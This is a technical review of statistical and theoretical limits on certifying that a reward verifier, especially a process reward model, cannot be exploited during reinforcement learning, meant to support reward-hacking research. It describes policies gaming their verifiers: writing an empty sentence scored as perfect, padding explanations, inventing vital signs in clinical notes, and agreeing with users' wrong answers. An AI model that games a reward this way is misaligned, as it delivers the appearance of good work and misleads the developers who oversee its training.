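A PASS means that this attacker, with this budget, on these problems, found no exploit above this threshold. The attacker may be a search over edits or a policy in training. A developer would like to know something much broader, that no policy can exploit the verifier. Let $\ell(x,a)$ be the undeserved gain in score that attack $a$ achieves on problem $x$, and let $\xi$ be the threshold. After a PASS, the tester knows that

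$$\ell(x,a) \le \xi \quad \text{for every pair } (x,a) \text{ that the probe tried}$$

The broader claim is true only if this holds for every possible pair. A single exploit refutes it, but no list of failed attacks can prove it, because any such list leaves out almost all the traces a policy could write.

If the tester picked the problems at random, the results support a statistical estimate for other problems from the same source under the same attack, but not for attacks that the probe never made.

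### No exploits on 67 problems

Drug trials raise the same question when nobody in the trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the "rule of three": if none of $n$ patients has the side effect, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about $3/n$. The exact limit is the rate $p$ at which a trial of this size would have a 5% chance of recording no cases:

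$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

In their first run, for example, Shihab and Afrin sampled 80 GSM8K solutions and attacked the 67 that had correct answers. They found 16 exploits in Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B when the aggregation rule was the mean, and none when it was the minimum. For $n = 67$ the formula gives 4.4%, so if the search could succeed on more than 4.4% of such problems, it would find no exploits in 67 attempts less than 5% of the time.

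In their larger run, on 107 solutions, they found one exploit under the minimum. That exploit refuted the claim that the PRM has none under this rule, but it hardly changed the upper limit on the exploit rate, which is about 4.4% for both zero in 67 and one in 107. If the true rate is one in 107, a run on 67 problems finds no exploit 53% of the time, so the earlier zero was unsurprising even though the PRM had an exploit.

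The calculation assumes a random sample, which Shihab and Afrin didn't have. They took the first suitable solutions in the GSM8K training split, so the larger run probably repeats most of the problems in the smaller one. The limit also applies to how often this search finds an exploit, which may be less often than one exists. For example, suppose the search finds an exploit on only half of the problems that have one. The limit on exploitable problems then doubles to 8.7%.

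| Problems attacked, none exploited | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 67 | 4.4% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The first row matters because the same reasoning applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for drug trials. If only 10 of the 67 problems involve percentages, the limit for percentage problems is 26%.

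### Rare exploits in a longer run

Suppose the starting policy writes a certain exploit once in every 100,000 outputs and the probe examines 24,000 outputs. Both numbers are invented. The chance that the exploit appears at least once is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-5})^{24{,}000} \approx 0.21$$

so about four probes in five would miss it. A training run of ten million outputs, slightly more than one pass over the DeepSeekMath questions, would contain about 100 copies. The chance that it contains none is around $e^{-100}$, which is zero for practical purposes. To have a 95% chance of seeing the exploit even once, the tester would need about 300,000 outputs.

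The calculation treats the policy as fixed and the outputs as independent. But a policy changes during training, and an exploit spreads only if it scores higher than other answers to the same problem.

Experiments on harmful outputs show how much a small sample can miss. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it complied at least once with 74.0% of the requests. Qwen2.5-7B also complied with 1.6% when it gave only its most likely answer, but with 63.9% over 10,000 answers, so the small test missed a difference between the two models.

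The judge's mistakes could account for some of this rise. If a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, then after 10,000 safe answers to each request, it would have flagged at least one answer for about 63% of requests. A tester who uses an imperfect reference reward to look for rare exploits has the same problem, and has to read the cases the search finds.

Forecasting needs fewer queries than sampling on this scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, then extrapolate from the queries with the highest probabilities. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk over 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Reinforcement learning breaks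 a similar assumption about outputs, because it moves the policy towards outputs that have scored well.

### Repeated samples and repeated runs

Shihab and Afrin tried 45 edits on each of the 67 solutions, making 3,015 edited traces. These are not 3,015 independent trials, because edits to the same solution share its problem, reasoning and original scores. If one padding edit fails because the solution already scores close to 1, the others will probably fail for the same reason. Putting 3,015 into the formula would therefore wrongly lower the limit from 4.4% to 0.1%.

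Their results under the mean show this clustering. In the larger run, the 44 exploits came from 18 problems. If the exploits had been spread at random across the 107 problems, they would have covered about 36. Shihab and Afrin therefore resample whole problems when they calculate confidence intervals. The software library *evalci* (2026) does the same for repeated answers to one question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that, on two popular benchmarks, allowing for clusters more than tripled the standard error in some cases.

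Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language-model benchmarks:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \rho(\bar n - 1)$$

Here $\bar n$ is the average number of measurements per problem and $\rho$ is the correlation between measurements on the same problem. The effective sample size is the total number of measurements divided by the design effect. With 45 edits per problem and a made-up correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 23, so the 3,015 edited traces give an effective sample size of about 131. At a correlation of 1, it falls to 67, the number of problems. If a run finds no exploits, every measurement has the same result and $\rho$ can't be estimated, so the cautious choice is to use the number of problems as the sample size.

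Clustering also affects how a tester should distribute samples across problems. Suppose the policy writes an exploit in 1% of its outputs on one problem in 1,000, and never on the others. The overall rate is still one in 100,000, but the chance of finding the exploit depends on how many problems the 24,000 outputs cover.

| Allocation of 24,000 outputs | Chance of seeing the exploit |
|---|---|
| 24,000 problems, one output each | 21% |
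| 2,000 problems, 12 outputs each | 20% |
| 24 problems, 1,000 outputs each | 2.4% |

In a closed-loop probe, all the traces come from one policy trained with one random seed. For predicting whether another run would produce hacking, the sample size is therefore the number of runs. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on the probability of hacking in the next run is 95% after one clean run, 63% after three, and 5% after 59. Few developers will pay for 59 training runs, so they can't rely on the count of clean runs alone.

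### How far a PASS should change the odds

The upper limits do not account for what the tester believed before the probe. The probability that a verifier is exploitable after a PASS depends on that earlier belief, the probe's power (the probability that an exploitable verifier gets a FAIL), and its false-alarm rate (the probability that a sound verifier gets a FAIL). "Exploitable" here means that the planned training run would find an exploit above the threshold.

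Take an earlier belief of 60%, a power of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, all invented. Out of 1,000 verifiers, 600 are exploitable and 360 of those get a PASS. Of the 400 sound ones, 380 get a PASS. The probability that a verifier with a PASS is exploitable is therefore

$$\frac{360}{360 + 380} \approx 49\%$$

With 90% power, only 60 exploitable verifiers get a PASS, and the probability falls to 60/440, or about 14%.

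| Power of the probe | Exploitable, after a PASS | Exploitable, after a FAIL |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 60% |
| 40% | 49% | 92% |
| 90% | 14% | 96% |

When the power is no higher than the false-alarm rate, the result carries no information. The middle row shows that a weak probe can still give a convincing FAIL, even though its PASS barely changes the odds.

The probe's power is hard to know, because a positive control measures it only for planted flaws, and a real flaw may be of a different kind. Suppose the probe finds 90% of flaws like the planted ones and none of the others, and that exploitable verifiers are split evenly between the two kinds. The average power is then 45%, and the probability that the verifier is exploitable after a PASS is 46%. Even if the probe found every flaw like the planted ones, that probability would be 44%.

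In this example, more problems or a longer search of the same kind can't bring the figure below that, and only a different kind of attack would help. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) likewise separates gaps in the evidence that more data can close from those it can't, for rare failures in general.

### Retrying until the probe gives a PASS

A developer who gets a FAIL can change the seed or the problems and run the probe again. If each probe has 90% power, an exploitable verifier has a 10% chance of passing a single probe but a 27% chance of passing at least one of three independent probes. The table uses the same 60% belief and 5% false-alarm rate as before.

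| What the reader knows | Probability that the verifier is exploitable |
|---|---|
| One probe, one PASS | 14% |
| A PASS after at most three tries, with the number of tries unknown | 29% |
| FAIL, FAIL, then PASS | 98% |
| Three probes, three PASSes | 0.2% |

Leaving out two failed attempts can therefore make an almost certainly exploitable verifier look fairly safe. The last row is too optimistic for most real probes, because repeating the same attack misses the same weaknesses, so the three results aren't independent.

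Stopping a single probe at a convenient moment causes a similar problem. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) notes that auditors often look at only 10 to 50 cases and decide along the way what to sample and when to stop, which violates the assumptions of classical tests. The paper treats an audit as a series of bets, so the auditor can stop at any point without raising the error rate.

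A small invented example shows the principle. A tester who wants to reject the hypothesis that an attack succeeds on at least 5% of problems starts with a stake of 1. Each clean problem multiplies the stake by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, and each exploit multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. If the true rate is 5%, the average multiplier is

$$0.95 \times \frac{0.99}{0.95} + 0.05 \times \frac{0.01}{0.05} = 1$$

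At that rate or any higher one, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The tester can therefore check the stake after every problem and reject the hypothesis once it reaches 20. That takes 73 clean problems, or 112 if the search also finds one exploit. The guarantee holds only if the tester carries every exploit forward, because starting again with a new stake after a bad result amounts to retrying until the probe gives a PASS.

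### What coverage of attack types can guarantee

A tester might try to strengthen a PASS by reporting how many types of attack the probe covered. Shihab and Afrin work out what such a figure can guarantee. They divide the attacks into $M$ cells, each a combination of edit type and size, and define a cell's severity as the largest exploit gain that any attack in it could achieve. Suppose a valid audit shows that the severity is at most $\varepsilon$ in a share $\rho$ of the cells, and let $U$ be the largest severity in the remaining cells. Then

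$$\text{worst severity} \le \max(\varepsilon, U), \qquad \text{average severity} \le \rho\,\varepsilon + (1-\rho)\,U$$

and at most a share $1-\rho$ of the cells can have a severity above $\varepsilon$. (In their version the audit follows a repair, so they add a term to $U$ for any damage that the repair does to cells outside the audited set.) Coverage therefore limits the average and the size of the tail. It doesn't limit the worst case, because nothing in $\rho$ constrains $U$.

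One example proves this. Suppose every cell has the same severity and all but one are repaired perfectly. With enough cells, coverage can be as close to 100% as one likes, but the unrepaired cell is as bad as before.

They also ran a simulation on a grid of 576 cells with known severities, scaled so that the worst was 1. A search explored the grid, and an idealised repair set the severity of every cell it reached to 0.0167.

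| Search steps | Share of cells covered | Worst remaining severity |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29% | 1.000 |
| 500 | 55% | 0.954 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.954 |
| 2,000 | 96% | 0.616 |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 0.149 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 0.017 |

At 96% coverage the average severity is at most 0.041, but the worst cell still has a severity of 0.616. A randomly chosen attack would usually produce a small gain, but training would push a policy towards the worst cell it could reach.

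Real probes also don't meet the formulas' requirements. A search alone never establishes $\varepsilon$, because failing to find an exploit in a cell after a few dozen tries doesn't prove that the cell has none.

A limit on the worst case needs a measure of how far any possible attack can be from one that the tester has audited. Shihab and Afrin prove that

$$\text{worst severity} \le \varepsilon + L\,r$$

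where $r$ is the distance from the most remote possible attack to the nearest audited one, and $L$ is the most that the exploit gain can change per unit of distance. The distance has to take account of the whole problem and the meaning of the edit, and the tester needs reliable upper limits on $L$ and $r$.

To illustrate the formula, they used numbers from their search on Qwen's PRM: $L = 0.46$, the largest value they observed, and an assumed $\varepsilon$ of 0.02. Auditing either the five or the 20 worst cells gave 0.48, because an entire edit type was still missing. Only auditing all 25 lowered it to 0.02. They stress that none of these figures is a certified limit. The true $L$ may be larger than the largest observed value, and the 25 cells don't cover everything a policy could write. A small change in text can greatly change a language model's output, so a useful upper limit on $L$ may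 be very hard to obtain.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable in principle

Even before a probe is run, the claim that no policy can exploit a given PRM is probably false. Skalse and colleagues proved that if a set of policies contains an open set (a region with room for small changes in every direction), two reward functions are unhackable on that set only if one of them is constant or both rank all the policies in the same order.

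The proof relies on a policy's average return being a weighted sum of rewards, where each reward is weighted by how often the policy takes that action in that state. If two such sums rank policies differently, some small change to a policy raises one and lowers the other.

An invented example with three kinds of trace shows how strict this is. The PRM gives 1 to a correct solution, 0 to a wrong one and 0.5 to an empty one. The true reward is 1 for the correct solution and 0 for the others. The PRM never scores a worse trace above a better one, but the PRM and the true reward are still a hackable pair.

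| Policy | Correct | Wrong | Empty | PRM's average score | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Moving from A to B raises the PRM's score but lowers the true reward, so training that stopped at B would do harm. Training all the way to the optimum would do no harm, because the policy with the highest PRM score writes only correct solutions.

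The theorem still applies if we look only at good policies, because the set of policies within a small distance of the best score also contains an open set. But the reversals there can be tiny. For example, a policy with 95% correct and 5% wrong solutions has a true average and a PRM score of 0.95. A policy with 94% correct and 6% empty solutions has a lower true average, 0.94, but a higher PRM score, 0.97.

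Skalse and colleagues proved that every finite set of policies has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this proof also requires that the policies' visit frequencies not all lie on a single line. It also derived the theorem about open sets as a special case of a broader theory. The finite result shows only that a suitable proxy exists, which is no reason to think that a particular PRM is one.

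This does not imply that ordinary training will go wrong. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, which holds for a language model with a length limit if the state is the text so far. But a network has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, so the policies it can express form a lower-dimensional subset of all policies, which contains no open set. A training run passes through only a few thousand of those policies. The theorem also doesn't show how much true reward is lost in a reversal or whether training would move toward one.

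Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that hackability doesn't guarantee hacking. They suggest ignoring reversals that reduce true reward only slightly and giving more weight to policies that training is likely to reach. A closed-loop probe with a threshold does roughly this, but its conclusion applies only to the runs performed.

### Small average error, large loss

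Training changes how likely each output is, so a verifier's low error on a test set may add little support to a PASS. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a simple model. If training includes a penalty for drifting from the starting policy and runs to its optimum, it multiplies the probability of each output by a factor proportional to $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the verifier's score and $\beta$ measures the optimisation pressure.

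In their model, good outputs have a true reward of 0 and bad ones −1, but the verifier gives good outputs 0 and bad ones a positive score. If that score is 0.5 and the starting policy produces bad outputs 0.1% of the time (both numbers are invented), the verifier's mean squared error on that policy's outputs is only $0.001 \times 1.5^2 = 0.00225$.

| Optimisation pressure $\beta$ | Share of bad outputs after training |
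|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 12.9% |
| 20 | 95.7% |

The verifier is the same in every row. A probe at a pressure of 4 would detect almost nothing, even though training at a pressure of 20 would ruin the policy.

The same effect occurred with a real model and judge. Qwen3.8-27B answered trivia questions after the user had said they believed a wrong answer, and it could choose only between the correct answer and the user's. The starting model chose wrongly 3.1% of the time. The judge rewarded agreement with the user, and optimising against it at a pressure of 4 raised the error rate to 37.7%. Replacing the judge's scores with true ones for 256 answers sampled from the starting model still left the error rate above 33%, because 97% of those samples were correct answers, where the judge's scores did little harm.

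In that experiment, they calculated the result of the optimisation from the formula without training a model. In another, they trained a model to write clinical notes, after using eight labelled notes from the starting model to correct the judge. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8%. Another language model supplied the reference reward because physicians couldn't review thousands of notes.

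Regret is how much less true reward a policy gets than it would if it were optimised for the true reward directly. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove an upper limit on regret that multiplies the verifier's error on the tested outputs by a coverage factor. This factor is large when the trained policy often produces outputs that were rare in the test. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a similar amplification factor from the distance between the policy's outputs and the reward model's training data.

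For best-of-N selection there is also a result in the other direction. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, a different group from the Huang and colleagues who tested answer verifiers, prove that for a fixed average squared error $\varepsilon^2$ there are cases in which the regret grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{N \varepsilon^2}$$

A reward model's error can all fall on a few outputs. Suppose a model is exact on 99% of outputs and overrates the other 1% by 0.2. Its average squared error is 0.0004, a root-mean-square error of 0.02. But a sample of 100 outputs has a 63% chance of containing at least one overrated output, and choosing the output with the highest reward favours overrated ones. On GSM8K with a general-purpose reward model, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of sampled outputs increased.

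How bad this looks depends on the measure. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) finds that best-of-N is optimal, up to constant factors, if regret is measured by how often its answer beats another policy's instead of by average reward.

These theorems don't show that a verifier with low error will cause harm. The upper bounds on regret can be far above the actual loss, and the lower bound holds for specially constructed cases. The formula for training assumes that the run reaches its exact optimum, but a real run may stop long before a rare output becomes common, or may never sample it.

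## Why might a verifier that passed on one dataset fail in live training?

A PASS comes from one set of problems, one starting policy, one amount of training and one kind of optimization pressure, and a live run usually changes several of these at once. Apparently no one has published a case of a PRM that passed a probe and then went through a monitored production run, so the evidence comes from experiments in which changing the conditions changed the result. Some of these experiments tested PRMs, while others tested language-model judges, answer checkers or general reward models, whose results apply to PRMs only if the same mechanism operates in both.

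### Harder problems and new subjects

The most direct evidence on PRMs comes from Shihab and Afrin, who used the same method to search Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B for exploits on GSM8K and the harder MATH-500.

| Result | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attacked | 107 | 82 |
| Exploits under the mean | 44 | 41 |
| Problems with an exploit under the mean | 16.8% | 23.2% |
| Problems with a gain above 0.10 under the mean | 3.7% | 2.4% |
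| Largest gain under the mean | 0.294 | 0.232 |
| Exploits under the minimum | 1 | 19 |

Under the mean, using harder problems made little difference. The search succeeded on a somewhat larger share of MATH-500 problems than GSM8K problems, but the 95% intervals overlap (14.6% to 32.9% for MATH-500, 10.3% to 24.3% for GSM8K), and large gains were no more common on MATH-500.

Under the minimum, the count rose from one to 19. The earlier run on 67 GSM8K problems had none, so with a threshold of zero the PRM would have passed on that sample and failed on MATH-500. But the largest of the 19 gains was 0.020, so with a threshold of 0.05 the PRM would have passed on both datasets. The count is also of edits rather than problems, so all 19 could come from one unusual solution.

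Padding at the end of a solution can't raise the minimum, so these exploits must have changed the lowest step's score, probably by overwriting that step. Suppose the steps of a correct solution score 0.99, 0.97 and 0.91, and the last one states the answer. Replacing that step with a wrong answer that scores 0.93 raises the minimum by 0.02. This works only if a correct step already has a low score. *VeriGate* found that Qwen's PRM gives low scores to many correct solutions to hard problems, so such steps may be more common in MATH-500 than in GSM8K.

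A new subject can make a larger difference for a weak language-model judge. Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini credited answers with meeting a rubric criterion, when a majority of their stronger judges disagreed, for 10.3% of criteria in medicine and 19.8% in science. During training on GPT-4o-mini's scores, the share of new credits that every stronger judge rejected was also higher in science, where it rose from 63% to 75%. The stronger verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, wrongly credited about 5% of criteria in both subjects. Testing a verifier on one subject therefore doesn't show whether its error rate will hold in another.

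### Problems with nothing left to learn

An easy dataset can also produce a PASS because the policy hardly changes. Under GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward, the policy gets no learning signal from a group of answers that are all correct. If the policy gets each answer right 95% of the time, about 66% of groups of eight will be all correct ($0.95^8$).

Arunkumar and colleagues had this problem when they moved their experiment from synthetic access-control rules to 14 real ones. The experiment uses an exact reward to score a model's explanations of access-control decisions. The real rules come from public collections for Cedar, Open Policy Agent and Gatekeeper, tools for controlling access to software. Most decisions under these rules depend on only one or two features, and the model already scored 0.759 before training. Even when it trained on the exact reward, 85 of the 150 updates had no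 effect because all the explanations in the group received the same score.

This explains why none of the verifiers did measurable damage on these rules, not even the sufficiency verifier, which rewards padding. Someone who looked only at the damage would have given that verifier a PASS. Before the run, Arunkumar and colleagues set a minimum for learning under the exact reward. The run missed it, so they don't count the result as a replication, and it is INCONCLUSIVE by the standard for closed-loop probes.

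A run with few useful updates can also harm the policy. In one repeat on the synthetic rules, the outcome-only verifier lowered the policy's true reward by 0.094, about as much as the sufficiency verifier did (0.093). The verifier's own score stayed at its maximum, so the drop didn't show in the training curve.

With a PRM, the same problem would be harder to notice. Graded scores rarely tie, so GRPO doesn't skip the update. If eight good solutions score between 0.995 and 0.999, GRPO divides their differences from the mean by a tiny standard deviation and makes a full-sized update from what may be pure noise. Counting skipped updates would miss this, so the tester would have to record how widely the scores vary within each group.

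Easy problems can even hide an exploit that a policy has already learned. After a policy had learned to pad its explanations in training with the sufficiency verifier, Arunkumar and colleagues tested it on real access rules. It still cited almost every feature (recall 0.965), but about 70% of the features it cited were relevant (precision 0.702), so the padding lowered its overall score only a little. That score, 0.779, was the highest in the comparison, ahead of the starting model (0.728) and the two models trained on the exact reward (0.740 and 0.745). The differences in overall score weren't statistically significant, but a tester who used that score as the reference would have seen no sign of the padding.

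### A more capable policy

The best evidence that the policy matters for PRMs comes from Gadetsky and colleagues. Their unsupervised PRM was safe with two policies for the length of the run but not with a third, though the policies differed in several ways.

Arunkumar and colleagues trained Phi-3.5-mini on the sufficiency verifier, varying only the model's starting skill. When it started with a true reward of 0.672, the damage was 0.017, too small to distinguish from zero. When it started at 0.764, the damage was 0.087, or 2.8 standard errors above zero. They had predicted this effect before the run. In a probe with the weaker version, the verifier would have seemed harmless.

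The comparison is less conclusive than it looks. A damage of 0.087 at 2.8 standard errors implies a standard error of about 0.031. If the first run's standard error was similar, the two runs differ by only about 1.6 standard errors. A run of 300 updates on this model showed no damage (−0.011, standard error 0.037), so more training didn't have the same effect as a better start.

The weaker model also learned the exploit, citing more features as training went on, as the policy did in every run with the sufficiency verifier. The amount of true reward lost to this padding, compared with training on the exact reward, depended on the model's skill. Perhaps a poor explanation loses little when the policy adds irrelevant features to it. Because the padding appeared in every one of these runs, a tester who read the explanations might have spotted the problem even where the damage was close to zero.

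Policy size, as distinct from skill, made little difference to Mahmoud and colleagues' results. They repeated the medical run with the weak verifier on policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. At both of these sizes and the original one, the panel rejected about 39% of newly credited criteria at the start of training and roughly 25 percentage points more by the end.

Which reward works best can also depend on how far the policy's training has progressed. In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied this with a simulated robot arm that has to open a cabinet. They copied the policy at several points in training, trained each copy briefly on a different candidate reward, and compared the copies on actual success. Early in training, the ranking was unstable or favoured a reward that gave credit for partial progress. Later, it consistently favoured a stricter reward that matched the task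 more closely.

Acting on this ranking raised the final success rate. Over eight runs, the average was 0.022 when training used the strict reward from the start, 0.163 when it began with the easier reward and then switched, and 0.089 when it switched later. Wu and colleagues also tried a task on which every method reached the ceiling and another on which every method failed, so neither task distinguished the rewards. The study used robots with hand-written or generated reward code and wasn't about hacking, so it is only an analogy for PRMs. It suggests repeating a probe from a later checkpoint, because a reward that works well early in training may not suit the later policy.

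### A longer run

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as optimisation continues. (They are a different group from the Gao and colleagues whose policy learned to write filler steps.) Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences between pairs of answers, optimised a language model against each proxy, and scored the results with both the proxy and the larger reward model. These reward models score whole answers to general instructions, so they are not PRMs.

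One of the questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest (0.23), and the large model also rated it well (0.48). Out of 100, the proxy's top answer was a muddled sentence about a tornado, which the proxy scored at 0.90 and the large model at −0.34. Out of 30,000, its top answer was a pothole, which the large model scored at 0.55, so the scores for a single question don't follow a smooth curve.

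Averaged over many questions, the curves are smooth. The reference reward rises, peaks and then falls, even though the proxy keeps rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gains in reference reward fit

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy model. Larger proxies have a smaller $\beta$, which means that they hold up better under pressure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-N formula from data on up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning isn't valid very close to the start, where its slope becomes infinite.

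Setting the derivative of the second formula to zero gives the peak:

$$\alpha - \beta \ln d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d_{\text{peak}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

The whole gain is gone at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times as far out. The following table uses invented values, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, and assumes that the proxy's gain equals $d$. (In the experiments, the proxy's score grew roughly in proportion to $d$.)

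| Distance $d$ | Proxy gain | Reference gain | Share of the proxy gain confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.45 | 72% |
| 3 | 3.0 | 1.68 | 56% |
| 4.5 (peak) | 4.5 | 1.79 | 40% |
| 8 | 8.0 | 1.35 | 17% |
| 12.2 | 12.2 | 0 | 0% |

Suppose the tester gives a FAIL if the gain in the reference reward is less than half the gain in the proxy reward. Probes that stop at a distance of 2 or 3 would both get a PASS. Without a penalty for drifting, the KL divergence in these experiments grew roughly with the square of the number of updates, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the updates. If the probe reached a distance of 2 after 100 updates, a live run of 400 updates would reach 8. The policy would then be worse than at the end of the probe, although its proxy reward would be four times as high.

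The rule would have produced a FAIL at a distance of about 3.5, before the reference reward began to fall, so comparing the two gains gives an earlier warning than waiting for a decline.

In these experiments, penalizing the policy for drifting from its starting point slowed the drift but didn't change the reference reward at a given distance, so the peak remained. A probe with a stronger penalty than the live run is therefore equivalent to a shorter probe. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that the penalty's effect may be sensitive to the training settings. The reference reward also peaked at almost the same distance for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

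Later work supports the peak better than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, but a quadratic in $d$ fits about equally well. The effect of the amount of preference data is also unsettled. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study found no explicit law for this effect, so developers can't use that study to calculate a safe distance based on the size of a reward model's training set.

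Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak verifier shows the same pattern with a rubric. The HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 and fell after step 200, while the training reward kept rising. With the strong verifier, the score improved until the end of the run, reaching 0.316. A 200-step probe would have made the weak verifier look useful.

They also propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten answers to each test question with the rubric in its prompt. The tester compares the probabilities the policy assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. As the policy learns to follow the rubric, the two probabilities move closer together. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. Under the weak verifier, it levelled off or reversed midway, while the training reward peaked at or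 near the final checkpoint. A PRM has no rubric to put in the prompt, so the method doesn't transfer directly.

Longer training produced more of the same kinds of exploitation. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three groups: the answer met only part of a requirement, left the required content unstated, or gave related content that wasn't what the criterion asked for. The proportions hardly changed during training and were similar for the weak and strong verifiers. In such a case, reading the outputs of a short probe can reveal the exploits well before the reference reward falls.

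In the direct evidence on PRMs, hacking develops less smoothly. In Cheng and colleagues' training run that used minimum scores, hacking began only at step 270, and a curve fitted to the first 200 steps would probably not have predicted it.

### A different mix of prompts

An exploit can spread on one set of prompts and die out on another, even if the verifier makes the same number of mistakes on both. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, showed this with a model small enough to calculate the probability of every possible answer. The task was to multiply two numbers from 2 to 9, which gives 64 prompts. For each prompt, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer, such as 47, which is not the right answer to any prompt.

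The experiment varied how many prompts shared the same wrong answer. The verifier's error rate stayed fixed because every prompt still had exactly one wrong answer. The hacked share here is the probability that an accepted answer is wrong, averaged over prompts.

| Condition | Hacked share | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.8% | 44.1% |
| After training, each wrong answer accepted on one prompt | 2.5% | 97.4% |
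| After training, the same wrong answer accepted on all 64 | 16.0% | 84.0% |

The last row is an average over ten runs, whose final hacked shares ranged from 2% to 56%. At three times the learning rate, hacking on the shared answer increased in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points, while the wrong answers that only one prompt accepted still became rarer.

The number of prompts that share an error matters because all the prompts train the same parameters. When the verifier rewards the answer 47 on one prompt, the model becomes more likely to write 47 on every prompt. Each prompt where the verifier rejects 47 makes that answer less likely. When Li, Pandey and Chen gave every prompt its own copy of the model, the number of prompts sharing the error no longer mattered.

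In a simplified version of their analysis, the main effect of this sharing is

$$\text{push towards the wrong answer} \;\propto\; u - V$$

where $u$ is the share of prompts on which the verifier accepts that answer and $V$ is the share of all responses that it accepts. Suppose an exploit works on 40% of prompts. On easy problems where the verifier accepts 70% of responses, this effect makes the exploit rarer. On hard problems where the verifier accepts 20%, the same effect makes it more common. A PASS on the easy set would then say little about the hard one. The bias can also go the other way, because a probe on one narrow type of problem may amplify an exploit that a broader live run would suppress.

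An ordinary count of the verifier's errors doesn't capture any of this. In another experiment, the verifier accepted two wrong answers for each prompt, one that was the same for every prompt and one that varied between prompts. Removing the shared error left the policy up to 38 percentage points more accurate after training than removing an equal number of the varying errors. The verifier's reward ended at 0.973 or higher in both cases, so the training curves wouldn't have shown the difference.

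The model has only about 100,000 parameters, the researchers planted the errors, and other effects of training are about as large as the one in the formula. They offer their account as a hypothesis about language models and have not tested it on one. But it fits the worst PRM exploit. The empty sentence that Qwen's PRM scored as perfect doesn't refer to the problem, so a policy can use it on every prompt. A policy can't do that with a false calculation that the PRM happens to accept on one geometry problem.

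### A different kind of pressure

Qwen's PRM resisted a search for adversarial token strings, yet a policy trained on its scores with GRPO collapsed into writing an empty sentence in place of a solution. So a PRM that withstands a strong attack can still fail against one that seems weaker. The token search used the PRM's gradients, which the policy had no access to, but it could only add a string to an existing solution, while the policy could drop the solution altogether.

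A verifier could also fail a probe but hold up in live training. Tiwari and colleagues attacked Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM by adding an optimised vector to the input instead of a token. One such vector substantially raised the scores of a whole batch of flawed solutions. But the vector doesn't have to correspond to any word or symbol, so a policy may have no way of writing it.

When a probe only ranks finished answers, its test isn't equivalent to a reinforcement-learning run with the same KL divergence from the starting policy. Selecting the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL divergence of about 5.9, by the formula $\ln N - (N-1)/N$. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same amount of optimisation. The two methods looked much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, although reinforcement learning had a larger gap between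 proxy and reference scores at first and later reached a higher peak reference score.

### An exploit found during agent training

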